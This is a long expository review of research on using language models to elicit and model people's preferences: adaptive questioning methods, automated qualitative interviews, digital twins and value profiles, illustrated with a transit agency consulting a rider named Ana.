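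The interview may still be more useful than this suggests. Eichelbeck and colleagues believe the fixed weights did well because they included a strong preference for low rent, which suited nearly all the simulated renters. The study used only four types of renter, all played by a language model. One set of weights would probably have suited a more varied population less well.

Like OPEN's prior, the random draws centre on zero and leave open whether the renter wants more or less of a feature. Their success suggests that it is safer to use a language model to identify what might matter to someone than to estimate how much it matters. If a model interviewed Ana and reported a coverage weight of 0.8, the agency would do better to treat coverage as a good candidate for the next question than to use 0.8 as its starting estimate.

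### Scoring questions by what the agency will do with the answers

Much like value-of-information methods, *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) scores each question by how much it should reduce uncertainty about the *ranking* of the available options. In the earlier example, plan B has full coverage, plan A has frequent buses, and plan C is a compromise that scores 0.6. If Ana's weight for coverage is known to lie between 0.7 and 0.9, she ranks B first, C second and A third whatever the exact weight, so further questions about the weight would score zero.

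A common scale also lets GUIDE compare different kinds of question. It can offer two options, ask which of two priorities matters more, or ask whether the person has a firm rule, such as a limit on risk. Ana, for example, might have a rule that she will not wait at her stop after ten at night, which no weight could express properly. GUIDE can also read free text and propose new considerations during the conversation. Some kinds of question rarely produced the large gains predicted for them, so Tiwari and colleagues had to adjust the scores according to how well recent questions had worked.

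One experiment tested GUIDE on investment advice. Claude Sonnet 5 simulated five investors, each with hidden weights, and each method recommended one of 75 portfolios after every question. Regret was the gap in score between the recommended portfolio and the best one for the investor. After one question, GUIDE's average regret was 0.278, compared with 0.678 for OPEN. After five, it was 0.038, over 90% lower than OPEN's.

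The variety of questions explains little of GUIDE's early lead. A version that asked only pairwise comparisons started at 0.279, almost the same as the full system. Both used features and starting beliefs drawn from a survey of real investors, and both could add considerations during the conversation. Versions without these started above 0.44. For some investors, variety became a drawback as the number of questions grew. The full system reached a low point quickly and then fluctuated, while the pairwise version kept improving and ended lower.

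Tiwari and colleagues also had newer language models conduct the whole exchange by themselves. GUIDE reached its best recommendation sooner than Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 mini for two of the five simulated investors and was competitive for the other three. Explicit calculation had a much larger advantage with the older models in Choudhury and colleagues' tests. Five simulated investors are too few to establish a trend, but the agency should compare any such system with a current chatbot before paying for it.

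### When to stop

GUIDE stops asking when its uncertainty about the ranking has stayed low for several questions in a row. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) instead scores each remaining question by how much it should help to predict the person's answers to a target set of other questions. It stops when the best remaining score is less than a fixed fraction of the first question's score. If the first question scored 0.50 bits and the fraction is one tenth, questioning ends when every remaining question scores below 0.05 bits.

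The test used real people's answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs about religion, politics, trust and similar subjects. VISTA learned how answers tend to go together from 3,956 American and British respondents. For each of 848 others, it revealed one recorded answer at a time and predicted answers that had not been revealed. It stopped after an average of 8.1 of the 131 questions, with 93.5% of the improvement in accuracy that the person's complete answers would have brought. A standard method from adaptive exams, which places everyone on a single scale, reached 42.2% at best.

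Those percentages make the difference look larger than it is. The two methods differed in accuracy by 1.65 percentage points, which suggests that even a complete questionnaire improved the predictions by only about three points. The result also varied by survey. On PrimeX, a smaller survey of opinions and general beliefs about the world, VISTA had achieved 62.5% of the improvement when it stopped, after about a quarter of the questions. The exam method did about as well there, but its stopping rule never took effect and it used nearly all of the ten questions allowed.

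Because VISTA replayed recorded answers, nobody took the shorter interview. Respondents had answered in the survey's order, so the test could not show whether a different order would have changed their answers. VISTA also depends on answers from thousands of earlier respondents. A town that has never surveyed its riders would have to give many of them a long questionnaire before it could give Ana a short one.

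### When preferences shift or the model is wrong

Every method above uses earlier answers to choose later questions. This saves time if the earlier answers reflect what the person thinks, but Ana may change her mind during the interview. She might begin by favouring frequent buses, as most people do in the abstract, and realise after a few scenarios that this would strand her elderly neighbour.

In the two-hypothesis example, suppose she picks the frequent plan twice before she changes her mind. If the agency treats her answers as independent, it is now about 99% sure that she puts frequency first. The expected gain from asking again has dropped from 0.53 to 0.03 bits, about 6% of its starting value. A rule that stops the interview once the expected gain falls below one tenth of its starting value would end it at this point, and the agency would never learn that she changed her mind. If the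 questioning continued, she would have to pick coverage twice just to bring the agency back to even odds.

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) studied such problems in simulations in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*. They focused on moral decisions, such as which of two patients should get a kidney, because research in psychology suggests that people work out their views on unfamiliar dilemmas as they answer. They simulated people using formulas with random weights, not language models. They compared two active-learning methods with picking pairs at random. One method was Bayesian and maximised the expected information gain. The other picked the pair closest to a tie under its current estimate. Each of the three methods could use up to 50 comparisons, and the researchers tested its predictions on 1,000 held-out comparisons.

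In the first set of simulations, the weights changed after 10, 20 or 30 comparisons. Some simulated people narrowed their attention to a single feature, some went from one feature to all of them, and some switched to entirely new weights. Both active methods were always ahead of random questions before the change. Afterwards, the outcome depended on how many features there were:

- With five features, the Bayesian method usually recovered. When people narrowed their attention to their most important feature after 10 comparisons, it was ahead of random questions again within 10 more. After a complete switch, it took up to 20.
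- With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 comparisons, both active methods often did no better than random questions for the rest of the interview, and sometimes did worse.

Random questions are less affected when the person's weights change because they don't depend on earlier answers. An active method chose its first 20 questions to test distinctions that mattered under the old weights, and some of those distinctions are irrelevant under the new ones.

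The second problem is *misspecification*, meaning that the questioner's model cannot represent how the person decides. Keswani and colleagues' questioners assumed a linear utility, while some of the simulated people followed if-then rules, let the importance of one feature depend on another, or used features that the questioner could not observe. The active methods lost their advantage over random questions as the mismatch grew. When people followed if-then rules and there were few features, active questions led to no better accuracy than random ones, and sometimes worse. When there were many features and only a few interactions between them, active questions still led to better accuracy after 30 comparisons.

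If Ana values her local route only when a bus comes at least once an hour, she follows an if-then rule of this kind. A questioner that assumes linear preferences then calculates the expected gain of each comparison from a model that doesn't fit her, and may use the whole interview to refine a fixed weight for coverage, though she has no such weight.

Ordinary inconsistency was less serious. When the simulated people made mistakes mainly in close calls, the Bayesian method kept its advantage even at high levels of error. When their weights changed from one question to the next, it was ahead only if the changes were slight. The agency can therefore still use expected information gain if Ana sometimes chooses at random between two similar plans, but choosing the questions carefully gains little if she weighs coverage differently each time she thinks about it.

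The agency can check for these problems by giving up some efficiency. Suppose 4 of each rider's 20 comparisons are random pairs that the system uses only for testing. The agency can't learn much about Ana from four answers, but 200 riders would provide 800 test cases. If the learned weights predicted those answers hardly better than the prior did, the agency would have reason to doubt the linear model or its list of features before it drew any routes. It could also spread the random pairs across the interview to see whether predictions based on the early answers got worse towards the end, as they would if many riders were changing their minds.

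## Long interviews conducted by language models

Random test pairs can show the agency that its list of features is wrong, but not which features are missing. An interview might reveal them. Ana could explain in her own words that she worries about missing her connection, and the interviewer could ask what happened the last time she missed one. Social scientists call this an in-depth or qualitative interview. Conducting one normally takes a trained person, so most such studies cover few people. Since 2023, several research groups have had language models conduct such interviews with hundreds of respondents.

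### How an automated interview works

In GATE, the language model gets a subject and a few instructions, and can invent cases. Automated interviewers follow a researcher's written plan and are designed to avoid suggesting anything. Geiecke and Jaravel (2025), in *Conversations at Scale*, published code for an automated interviewer that other researchers can adapt. It consists of a chat window and a single language model, which was GPT-4o in their text interviews. Before each question, the model receives the researcher's instructions and the conversation so far.

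The instructions include a *topic guide*, which lists the subjects to cover and roughly how many questions to ask about each. The guide also sets the opening question, which is the same for every respondent. For the bus network, the first part might have 30 questions about what riders need from the service, and the second part might have five about what they would change first.

Geiecke and Jaravel took the rules for asking questions from *Qualitative Literacy*, sociologists Mario Small and Jessica Calarco's guide to judging interview research. The most important rule is to let the respondent raise the topics and never suggest an answer, "not even a broad theme". The model should also ask about particular events, find out why people see things as they do, welcome every view and ask one question at a time. If Ana says the bus is unreliable, the model may ask her to describe the last time that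 happened, but not whether she missed her connection, because that would suggest an answer.

Under the rule against suggestions, an interview can miss objectives that people don't think to mention. The students in Bond and colleagues' study failed to list more than half of the objectives that they later recognised as their own. A strictly neutral interviewer can't show Ana a list of possible objectives, so if she doesn't think of evening service, it will probably not appear in the transcript.

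When the model has worked through the guide or the respondent wants to stop, the model ends the interview by replying with a short code, which the chat window replaces with a closing message. Another code ends the interview if the respondent writes something illegal or unethical. For interviews about what makes life meaningful, Geiecke and Jaravel added a code that brings up links to mental health services when answers might indicate depression. Unlike GUIDE or VISTA, the system does not calculate how much another question would add.

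The researchers then have to *code* the transcripts, which means labelling what each one contains. Geiecke and Jaravel do this in two passes. In the first, one model summarises every interview and another reads the summaries together and proposes themes. This is quick, but language models are poor at counting, so in the second pass a model reads one full transcript at a time and records whether the respondent mentioned a given theme, with a one-sentence reason. On 38 transcripts, the model's labels had an average correlation of 0.63 with those of two research assistants, whose labels had a correlation of 0.75 with each other.

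### What interviews add to comparisons

Interviews can turn up considerations that a designer would have missed. When Geiecke and Jaravel's system interviewed 211 Americans about what makes their lives meaningful, 17% mentioned pets, the same share that mentioned religion. A researcher listing possible answers in advance could easily have left pets out.

Long interviews can also reveal the reasons for a choice and the conditions attached to it. In a later study of 800 Americans' views on the second Trump administration, some people opposed tariffs because they expected higher prices, while others supported them because they expected factory jobs to return. A pairwise comparison shows that Ana prefers the plan that keeps her local route, but in an interview she might add that she would give up the route if the agency guaranteed her a taxi at night.

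Interviews are much less useful for finding exact trade-offs. Ana might mention coverage five times and fares once, and still accept a cut in coverage to save 50 cents a ride. Counting how many riders mention each theme doesn't reveal these trade-offs either, because the counts depend on how the researchers ask. Geiecke and Jaravel randomly assigned people to an interview about meaning in life or to a form with empty text boxes. In the interviews, 31% named work as a major source of meaning, compared with 22% on the form.

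It makes more sense to find the considerations through interviews and weigh them through comparisons than to have the interviewer ask Ana how many cents her route is worth to her. Conjoint analysis was designed to avoid hard questions like that.

Geiecke and Jaravel tested the first of these steps. They turned the interviews about the Trump administration into 35 chains of reasoning, such as "tariffs raise prices, which strains household budgets", and put them into an ordinary survey of 300 new people. Each person saw only the chains that matched their overall view. Of those with a negative view, 82% said the survey covered all their major reasons, as did 76.5% of those with a positive view. Some respondents may have adopted a plausible reason when they read it, so these figures could be too high. Even so, the agency could interview a few dozen riders and add timed connections to its list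 of features before asking for comparisons.

### The first experiments

*Automated Interviewer or Augmented Survey?* (Cuevas, Brown and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a language model's follow-up questions are better than a fixed script. The researchers randomly assigned 399 employees of a large technology company to one of three chatbots. Each chatbot asked three main questions about priorities for AI systems, with two follow-ups to each. One used follow-ups that the researchers had written in advance. The other two used GPT-3.5 to write follow-ups based on the person's answers, and one of these also ended with a summary for the person to confirm.

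The tailored follow-ups didn't get people to say more. Participants wrote 258 words on average with the scripted chatbot, and 255 and 242 with the two tailored versions. But they were more satisfied with the tailored versions, rating them 6.7 and 7.1 on an 11-point scale, compared with 5.2 for the scripted one. The group that got a summary also used a more varied vocabulary than the scripted group, which is at best a loose sign of richer answers. Overall, participants would have slightly preferred a human interviewer.

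Of the 122 people who received a summary, 115 agreed with it. Asking people to confirm a summary is an easy way to catch serious misunderstandings, but agreeing with a summary takes less effort than correcting it, and an accurate summary can still leave out something important.

Chopra and Haaland's *Conducting Qualitative Interviews with AI*, also from 2023, investigated why many people own no shares. According to Geiecke and Jaravel, the interviewer combined several language models. The study found that many people thought investing required enough knowledge and experience to pick good shares and avoid bad ones. Respondents' interview answers also predicted their choices in a survey months later. Coordinating several models took time, and respondents typically waited six seconds for the next question, whereas Geiecke and Jaravel's single model replies almost at once.

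### Comparisons with human interviewers

Geiecke and Jaravel had sociology PhD students grade transcripts on a scale where 1 is the worst human expert, 3 an average one and 5 the best. In a first test, the students graded 20 of the model's text interviews against what an expert could have achieved in the same chat window. The average grade was 2.95, and no interview received a 5. Two students graded each transcript, and their grades had a correlation of only 0.41, so even specialists disagree about what makes a good interview.

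A second test included real human interviewers, four PhD students or recent graduates. The graders did not know how each interview had taken place. They gave every transcript one grade relative to an expert using text chat and another relative to an expert meeting the respondent in person:

| Interviewer | Transcripts | Grade relative to text chat | Grade relative to meeting in person |
|---|---|---|---|
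| Human, face to face | 15 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Human, text chat | 16 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| Language model, text chat | 16 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Language model, voice | 17 | 3.9 | 3.4 |

There were so few transcripts that the model's lead over human interviewers in text chat could be due to chance. The voice version did about as well as in-person human interviewers, but the graders saw only written transcripts, so they couldn't judge how well an interviewer responded to a hesitation or a change of tone. The interviews also lasted no more than half an hour, while sociologists' interviews often run much longer.

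*AI Conversational Interviewing* (Wuttke, Aßenmacher and colleagues, 2024) compares six interviews by university students with five by GPT-4, all with the same questions about politics and democracy. The students had just received a ten-minute lesson on interviewing. Two research assistants checked everything the interviewers said against the interviewing guidelines and found an average of 72 violations per interview for GPT-4 and 64 for the students.

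GPT-4 and the students made different mistakes. The guidelines called for a follow-up question whenever an answer was surprising or unclear, and GPT-4 accounted for 88% of the failures to ask one. It also accounted for 67% of the cases where an interviewer judged an answer, usually by praising it. The students accounted for 94% of the failures to restate what the respondent had said, and for 75% of the cases where an interviewer suggested an answer. People gave longer answers to GPT-4 (an average of 52 words, compared with 33 for the students), but the assistants rated those answers as slightly less specific.

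Eleven interviews are too few to establish precise rates, and the students were beginners. Still, missing follow-ups would be a serious fault for the transit agency. When Ana says she wants "a bus I can rely on", the agency needs a follow-up question to learn what she means. GPT-4 had asked suitable follow-ups in the researchers' internal tests, and they suspect that it stopped doing so because of minor changes to the prompt.

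In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) also found few follow-ups when a voice version of GPT-4o interviewed 15 students about their use of AI. The model asked for an example or more detail in only 21 of its 428 turns. In 116 turns, it merely acknowledged the answer, and one participant complained that it kept saying "wow, that's interesting". The researchers had told it to ask one question at a time, but 66 of the 230 turns with questions contained more than one, and participants often answered only the first. If the model asked Ana how often she travels at night and whether she feels safe at the stop, she might just say "twice a week".

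The model also interrupted people, paused so long that they wondered whether it was still working, and ended one interview while the participant was still talking. It sometimes agreed with opinions that participants had not settled on. When one participant described possible uses of AI at work, the model added that AI could improve accuracy in certain fields.

Zhang and colleagues deliberately used simple instructions, so a more refined prompt might produce better interviews. They doubt that instructions alone are enough and suggest that the software check each question against the rules before the model asks it. Such checks could bring back the delays of Chopra and Haaland's system unless they run while the respondent is talking.

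### From eleven interviews to hundreds

Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Conversational Interviewing*, tried the method on a larger scale. In autumn 2025, they recruited people in Germany through two online panels and randomly assigned 1,039 of them to a voice interview, a text chat or a choice between the two. The interviews covered migration policy and were followed by a standard survey on the same subject. The researchers had tested their prompts with GPT-4o. When OpenAI released GPT-5 shortly before the study began, the researchers tried the prompts with it too, but it strayed from the subject and asked too many follow-up questions, so they used GPT-4o for the text chats. A newer model is not necessarily a better interviewer, so the agency would have to test its prompts again after every change of model.

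Before collecting any data, Wuttke and colleagues registered what would count as success:

- Fewer than 1% of respondents would report offensive or inappropriate behaviour by the interviewer.
- Average ratings of the interviewer would be above the middle of the scale.
- Ratings of the interview would not be far below those of the standard survey.

The results met the first two conditions, and met the third on most measures. Respondents found the interviewer polite, clear and impartial, and to a lesser degree compassionate. They rated the interview as more engaging than the survey, and a large majority said it captured their views better. But many would prefer the standard survey next time, especially those who had typed their answers. In the chats, answers got shorter after about the tenth exchange, which suggests people were getting tired.

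The comparisons with the survey include only the 571 people who completed the interview and whose records the researchers could match. About a quarter of the records were lost because respondents had to type in an identification number by hand, which is easy to fix. Other respondents gave up, mostly those who could only answer by voice. People who disliked the interview were probably more likely to quit, so the full group might have rated it lower.

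Speaking takes less effort than typing, but the voice interviews had more technical problems. They produced an average of 609 words in about 8 minutes, while text chats produced 300 words in about 12 minutes. However, only 56% of people using voice reported no difficulty giving answers, compared with 79% of those using text. Most people who could choose picked text, but the few who chose voice were the most enthusiastic about the interviews, so the agency should offer both.

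The transcripts showed differences that were hard to see in the survey. On an 11-point scale of attitudes to immigration, supporters of the Social Democrats and of the liberal Free Democrats were only about 1.4 points apart. But social cohesion made up 19% of what the Social Democrats' supporters talked about, compared with 9% for the Free Democrats' supporters. The researchers call these party comparisons exploratory. About half of respondents' statements were plain claims or judgments, and only 12% to 21%, depending on the party, explained causes.

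Companies have begun to use the method too. In December 2025, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer*, which reports what 1,250 professionals told the company's automated interviewer about working with AI. Zhang and colleagues credit the project with showing that such interviews can work in several languages and on a large scale, and that open answers can be turned into structured data. More interviews make rare considerations easier to find, but they don't make up for follow-up questions that the interviewer never asked.

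### Why good ratings don't show accuracy

Respondents tend to approve of these interviews. In Geiecke and Jaravel's study of meaning in life, 43% would have chosen an AI interviewer again, 19% would have chosen a human, and the rest did not mind. Several said they could be honest because nobody was judging them. But people can be comfortable without going into detail. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, five of the 15 participants felt more at ease or more willing to share with the voice interviewer, while another saw no need to "delve deeper" into their answers.

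Respondents' ratings of accuracy are not much more informative. In Geiecke and Jaravel's study, people who were interviewed gave their interviews 3.58 out of 4 for how well they captured what makes life meaningful, and people who filled in text boxes gave their own answers 3.45. These ratings hardly reflected the differences between the two groups' responses. The interviewed group wrote 460 words on average and the other group 190. When two sociology PhD students compared 20 pairs of responses, they found the interview more informative in 75% of their judgments and the text boxes in only 2.5%.

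Neither the ratings nor the sociologists' judgments show whether an interview measured anyone's priorities correctly. Suppose Ana counts coverage twice as heavily as frequency, while another rider does the opposite, and they would choose different plans. Both could truthfully give the top mark to an interviewer's summary that said "You want frequent buses, but you also want every neighbourhood to have a route." To check whether the transcript captured Ana's priorities, the agency would have to use it to predict her choices in held-out cases. It would also need to know whether the interviewer had influenced her answers.

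### Cost, consistency and trust

Half-hour interviews with 500 riders would take human interviewers 250 hours, not counting scheduling and transcription. A language model can conduct many interviews at once, and Geiecke and Jaravel say their system can conduct thousands within hours. People still have to write the topic guide, test the prompt and check a sample of the labels.

A language model can also ask every respondent the same opening question and respond equally patiently to each. One of Zhang and colleagues' participants, who spoke English as a second language, appreciated that the interviewer never seemed confused by the way they talked. The quality of the questions is less consistent. In Geiecke and Jaravel's comparison, grades for text interviews ranged from 1 to 5 relative to an expert using text chat, both for the model and for human interviewers.

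It is hard to tell who is missing from automated interviews. Wuttke and colleagues recruited from online panels, whose members are used to digital surveys, and warn that other people may find the technology harder to use. They did not run human interviews alongside the automated ones, so their dropout figures don't show whether more people would have stayed with a human interviewer. Geiecke and Jaravel suspect that some of their respondents had a chatbot write their answers. A transit agency has particular reason to worry about whom it misses, because some of the people who depend most on the bus may not have a computer or a good phone.

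Riders may also object to automated interviews. Zhang and colleagues' participants found them acceptable for standardised tasks, but many saw them as a sign of indifference when more was at stake. One said they suggested that a company "didn't have time to sit down". Residents about to lose their only route could easily think the same of the agency. The agency could use a language model to interview riders across the town and send a person to interview those on Ana's street.

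## Turning answers into a model of the person

The agency has a transcript of Ana's interview and comparisons, but it needs to predict what she would think of plans she has never seen. GATE gives the whole transcript to a language model, and OPEN fits priority weights to a person's choices. A third method predicts from a *text profile*, a short description of what the person values, which a language model writes from the transcript.

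### Three kinds of predictor

Suppose Ana mostly chose wide coverage over frequent buses, and mentioned that she will not wait at her stop after ten at night. The agency is considering a plan that keeps every outer route but moves her last bus from 9:45 to 10:30 p.m. A model that weighs only frequency, coverage and fares would predict that she likes the plan, because it doesn't account for the time of the last bus. A language model with the whole transcript could connect the new timetable to her remark and predict that she would dislike the plan. It could do the same from a text profile only if the profile included the remark.

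| Predictor | What goes in | What comes out | How Ana can correct it | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with the whole transcript | Everything she said | An answer to any question in words | She can amend the transcript, but can't see which parts led to a prediction | It may answer as a typical person would, and ignore what is particular to her |
| Priority weights | Her choices between options with listed features | A few numbers, and a probability for each new choice | She can change a number, if she knows what it means | It misses firm rules, conditions and features that nobody listed |
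| Text profile | Her transcript or her past judgments | A paragraph that a language model uses to predict | She can read it and rewrite it | It leaves out details and rarely contains amounts |

Few riders could say whether a coverage weight of 2 is right, so the agency can restate it as a trade-off. If Ana's weight for a one-dollar fare cut is 1, a coverage weight of 2 implies that she would pay up to two dollars more per ride to keep every outer route, and she can dispute that.

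Predictions made from whole transcripts are harder to check, because the model's explanation may not match what produced the prediction. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) proposes a predictor that shows which survey answers affect a prediction, in which contexts and in which direction. If such a predictor treated Ana's remark as a reason against the 10:30 bus, she could reply that she had only meant winter nights.

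### Simulating a thousand people

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested the whole-transcript approach with 1,052 Americans. An automated interviewer talked to each of them for about two hours. It followed a script by sociologists that ranged from life stories to views on policing, and added its own follow-up questions. Participants then completed the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances, as well as a personality test, five experiments and five economic games with real money. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

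The researchers built an *agent* for each person by putting the whole transcript into GPT-4o's prompt and telling the model to imitate that person. For each survey question, the model interpreted the options, considered why the person might choose each one, then predicted the answer.

Because people don't always repeat their own answers, the researchers reported *normalised accuracy*:

normalised accuracy = share of a person's answers that the agent matches / share of those answers that the person repeats later

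Say Ana answers 20 questions and gives the same answer to 16 of them two weeks later, so her consistency is 80%. If her agent matches 14 of her original answers, its accuracy is 70% and its normalised accuracy is 0.70 / 0.80, or about 0.88.

In the study, the agents matched 68.85% of people's answers to the General Social Survey. People repeated 81.25% of their own answers, so the agents' normalised accuracy was 0.85. Agents given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71, and those given a paragraph the person had written about themselves scored 0.70.

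A score of 0.85 does not mean that the agent is right 85% of the time. Even with no information about a person, guessing at random would have scored about 0.33 in this study, and always guessing the most popular answer can score much higher. If 12 of Ana's 20 answers are also the most popular ones, that method scores 0.75. The score also rises when people are less consistent. If Ana had repeated only 12 answers, her agent's 14 matches would give it a score of 1.17.

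The average also combines very different questions. The agents matched 97% of answers about marital status, which often comes up in a life story, but 52% of answers about whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on mass transit.

The economic games more closely resemble Ana's choice between her own fare and other people's routes. In one, a participant decides how much of a sum of money to give to someone else. In these games, agents that had a person's interview predicted that person's choices no more accurately than agents that had only demographic facts.

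### What changed in the 2026 revision

In 2026, Park and colleagues revised the paper and reran the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5. They first checked all 54,694 pairings of survey and interview questions and dropped 27 survey questions that closely resembled an interview question. The new model was about four percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o on the General Social Survey, and the interview agents matched 69.4% of answers.

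In the original 2024 results, interviews seemed clearly better than survey answers as a source, with a normalised accuracy of 0.85 compared with 0.76 in a test on 100 people, but in the revision there was no significant difference between them. The earlier test withheld all of a person's answers in the same category as the question, while the new one withheld only the questions the agent had to predict. Using both sources added about three points. If the agency only wants to predict answers to more survey questions, a good questionnaire may be as useful as a long interview.

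The interviews could also have been much shorter. When the researchers randomly removed 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

A newer model did not solve the problem with the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agents' average error was 0.28 with interviews and 0.27 with demographic facts alone. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and people's own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21. The agents acted too much like people trying to maximize their earnings. The researchers suggest that interviews may bring out the values people express but not how they act on those values when money or reputation is at stake.

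The agents also made people's opinions too predictable from their political ideology. The average correlation between attitudes and ideology was 0.26 in people's own answers, compared with 0.57 for agents given demographic facts and 0.38 for those given interviews and survey answers. A town that relied on simulated riders could therefore see sharper political divisions over buses than exist.

Several of the researchers now have a financial interest in this technology. Three co-founded Simile, which simulates human behaviour; a fourth holds shares in it; and a fifth co-founded a similar company. According to the paper, they designed the study and collected the data before either company existed, but revised the manuscript afterwards.

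### Tests on new questions

The strongest criticism comes from Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of over 500 answers from each of about 2,000 Americans. Language models with all of a person's answers in the prompt, known as digital twins, had already scored about 0.88 on this dataset, relative to people's own consistency. Peng and colleagues invited the same people back for 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation, and gave the same questions to the twins:

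| What the model had about each person | Average accuracy | Average correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy here depends on how close the twin's answer is to the person's. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one sixth of the scale and scores 0.833. By this measure, over 500 answers were hardly more useful than 14 demographic facts. The correlation shows a clearer benefit but is still weak.

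Peng and colleagues calculated the correlation across people for each question, which shows whether the twins' answers reflect differences between people. In the original study, Park and colleagues had calculated it across questions for each person, which usually gives higher numbers. Ana and her agent might both rate safe stops as important and the colour of the buses as unimportant. That would produce a high correlation across questions, even if the agent's answers reflected nothing about her that isn't true of most riders.

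Peng and colleagues also objected that outsiders could not check how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions, because the transcripts were not public. The 2026 revision's check for overlap partly answers this, although the transcripts remain unavailable. The revision also repeated one of Peng and colleagues' tests on 200 people. Agents given only demographic facts agreed with a generic simulation 75% of the time and with the actual person 61% of the time. Agents given interviews and survey answers agreed with the generic simulation 64% of the time and with the actual person 73% of the time, so their answers reflected something about the individual.

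The two teams used different questions and different models, so it isn't certain why their results differ. One likely reason is that Park and colleagues' test questions were closer to what people had already discussed. Their interviews contained direct answers to about one in ten survey questions and enough information to infer answers to about four in ten more. Ana's views on policing probably wouldn't help much in predicting her choice of bus plan, so the agency should interview her about buses. It's less clear what else it should ask. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) notes that researchers don't yet know which kinds of interview data are most useful for building twins.

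Even a twin that predicts well may not save the agency many interviews. As *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) points out, most tests measure how well twins predict withheld answers, but not how many real answers a study could do without.

### Profiles that a person can read

Ana probably won't read her whole transcript to check it, but she could check a paragraph. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) studied how much information a predictor loses when it works from such a paragraph. One language model read some of a person's past ratings and wrote a *value profile*, a description of the values that could explain them. A second model, trained on other people's ratings, used the profile to predict the rest of the person's ratings. The six datasets included opinion surveys, moral judgments and ratings of offensive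 text.

They measured information by how much it reduced the prediction error. Suppose the error is 1.00 with no information about a person, 0.80 with their past ratings and 0.86 with a profile. The ratings reduce the error by 0.20 and the profile by 0.14, so the profile preserves 70% of the useful information in the ratings. On the four large datasets, the best profiles preserved more than 70%. These profiles were also more informative than demographic facts on every dataset that included such facts, except a survey of American political opinions, where party and ideology predict a great deal.

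Assigning everyone to one of eight profiles predicted American opinions and one set of toxicity ratings about as well as giving each person their own profile. Moral judgments were harder to group this way. A few profiles might describe most riders' views on fares, but the agency should be careful about using shared profiles for riders' reasons for wanting a bus.

Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026), in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, found that a profile condensed from a person's survey answers can work slightly better than the full set of answers. They condensed the answers of 100 people from Twin-2K-500 into three parts: background, way of making decisions, and preferences and priorities. Compared with the raw answers, these profiles improved accuracy by 1.27 percentage points with GPT-5.4 nano and 1.19 with GPT-5.4 mini, both small models. The gain came mostly from the part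 on preferences and priorities and was concentrated in questions about prices, which made up a third of the score. When each of the 17 tasks counted equally, the overall gain remained significant only for GPT-5.4 mini.

These results don't necessarily contradict Sorensen and colleagues' finding that past ratings predict better than profiles. Their predictor was trained for the task and received the same kind of ratings it had to predict. The small models in Ye and colleagues' study had to find the relevant answers among hundreds on other subjects, so condensing the record may have helped.

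Ye and colleagues also varied how far the profile could go beyond what people had said. They allowed only direct evidence in the strictest version and told the model to "infer aggressively" in the loosest. The extra inference did not significantly improve accuracy. The agency could therefore keep Ana's profile close to her own words, which would help her recognise mistakes.

When Sorensen and colleagues changed a profile, the predictions changed to match. If Ana's profile said that she "values wide coverage", she could change this to "wants to keep her own route", and the correction would affect every later prediction. But Sorensen and colleagues leave the question of whether people feel their profiles represent them to future research.

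### Building an evaluator through dialogue

Ana could also help build the predictor from the start. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) presents a system that creates a personal *reward function*, a rule that scores how well an AI system behaves. In some earlier methods, a user described the behaviour they wanted and a language model used that description to assign scores. This assumes that users already know what they want and can put it into words. The new system adds a dialogue in which a language model helps users clarify their preferences before it turns them into a reward function.

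If Ana began with "a bus I can rely on", such a dialogue could help her work out that she mainly worries about missing her connection. The resulting evaluator could then score any bus plan on her behalf. But if the model steered her towards a view during the dialogue, the evaluator would score plans as if that view were her own.

### Choosing from thousands of options

A planner with a clear list of priorities may not want an interview at all. Jovine, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LISTEN to Your Preferences*, had a language model pick one option from a long list, guided by an expert's written priorities. One task was to choose from about 5,000 timetables for a university's final exams. The others were choosing flights and headphones. They tested two methods:

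- LISTEN-U asks the model for a priority weight for each numerical feature and uses a linear utility to score every option. The model then looks at the winning option, criticises it and revises the weights, and the process repeats.
- LISTEN-T shows the model random batches of options and has it choose a winner from each. The model then picks the best of the winners.

LISTEN-U did best on exam timetables but failed on one set of flights. LISTEN-T was more dependable and always beat random choice and a formula that weighted every feature equally. Reviewing the winning option seems important, since weights that a model stated only once were useless in Eichelbeck and colleagues' housing study.

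The researchers also tried to predict when linear weights would work. Their *concordance* measure is the share of 1,000 random sets of weights that rank the expert's choice first. It was 0.001 for the exam timetables, even though LISTEN-U did best there. A long list can itself lower concordance, since random weights will rarely rank one particular timetable first out of thousands, even if the expert's preferences are linear.

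A test with headphones is more informative because the list stayed the same. Jovine and colleagues added firm requirements, such as a strict budget, to the written priorities. Concordance fell from 0.232 to 0.053 and LISTEN-U did much worse, while LISTEN-T did about as well as before. A firm requirement such as Ana's ten o'clock limit should therefore rule out plans before any weights apply.

The evidence that language models understand a person's priorities is weaker than the results on exam timetables suggest. Removing the expert's priorities from the prompt barely changed those results, because the features, such as students with two exams at once, already implied the goal. The written priorities did improve the choice of headphones, but each task relied on a single expert, who ranked at most 100 of the options.

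### Whether a model acts on stated priorities

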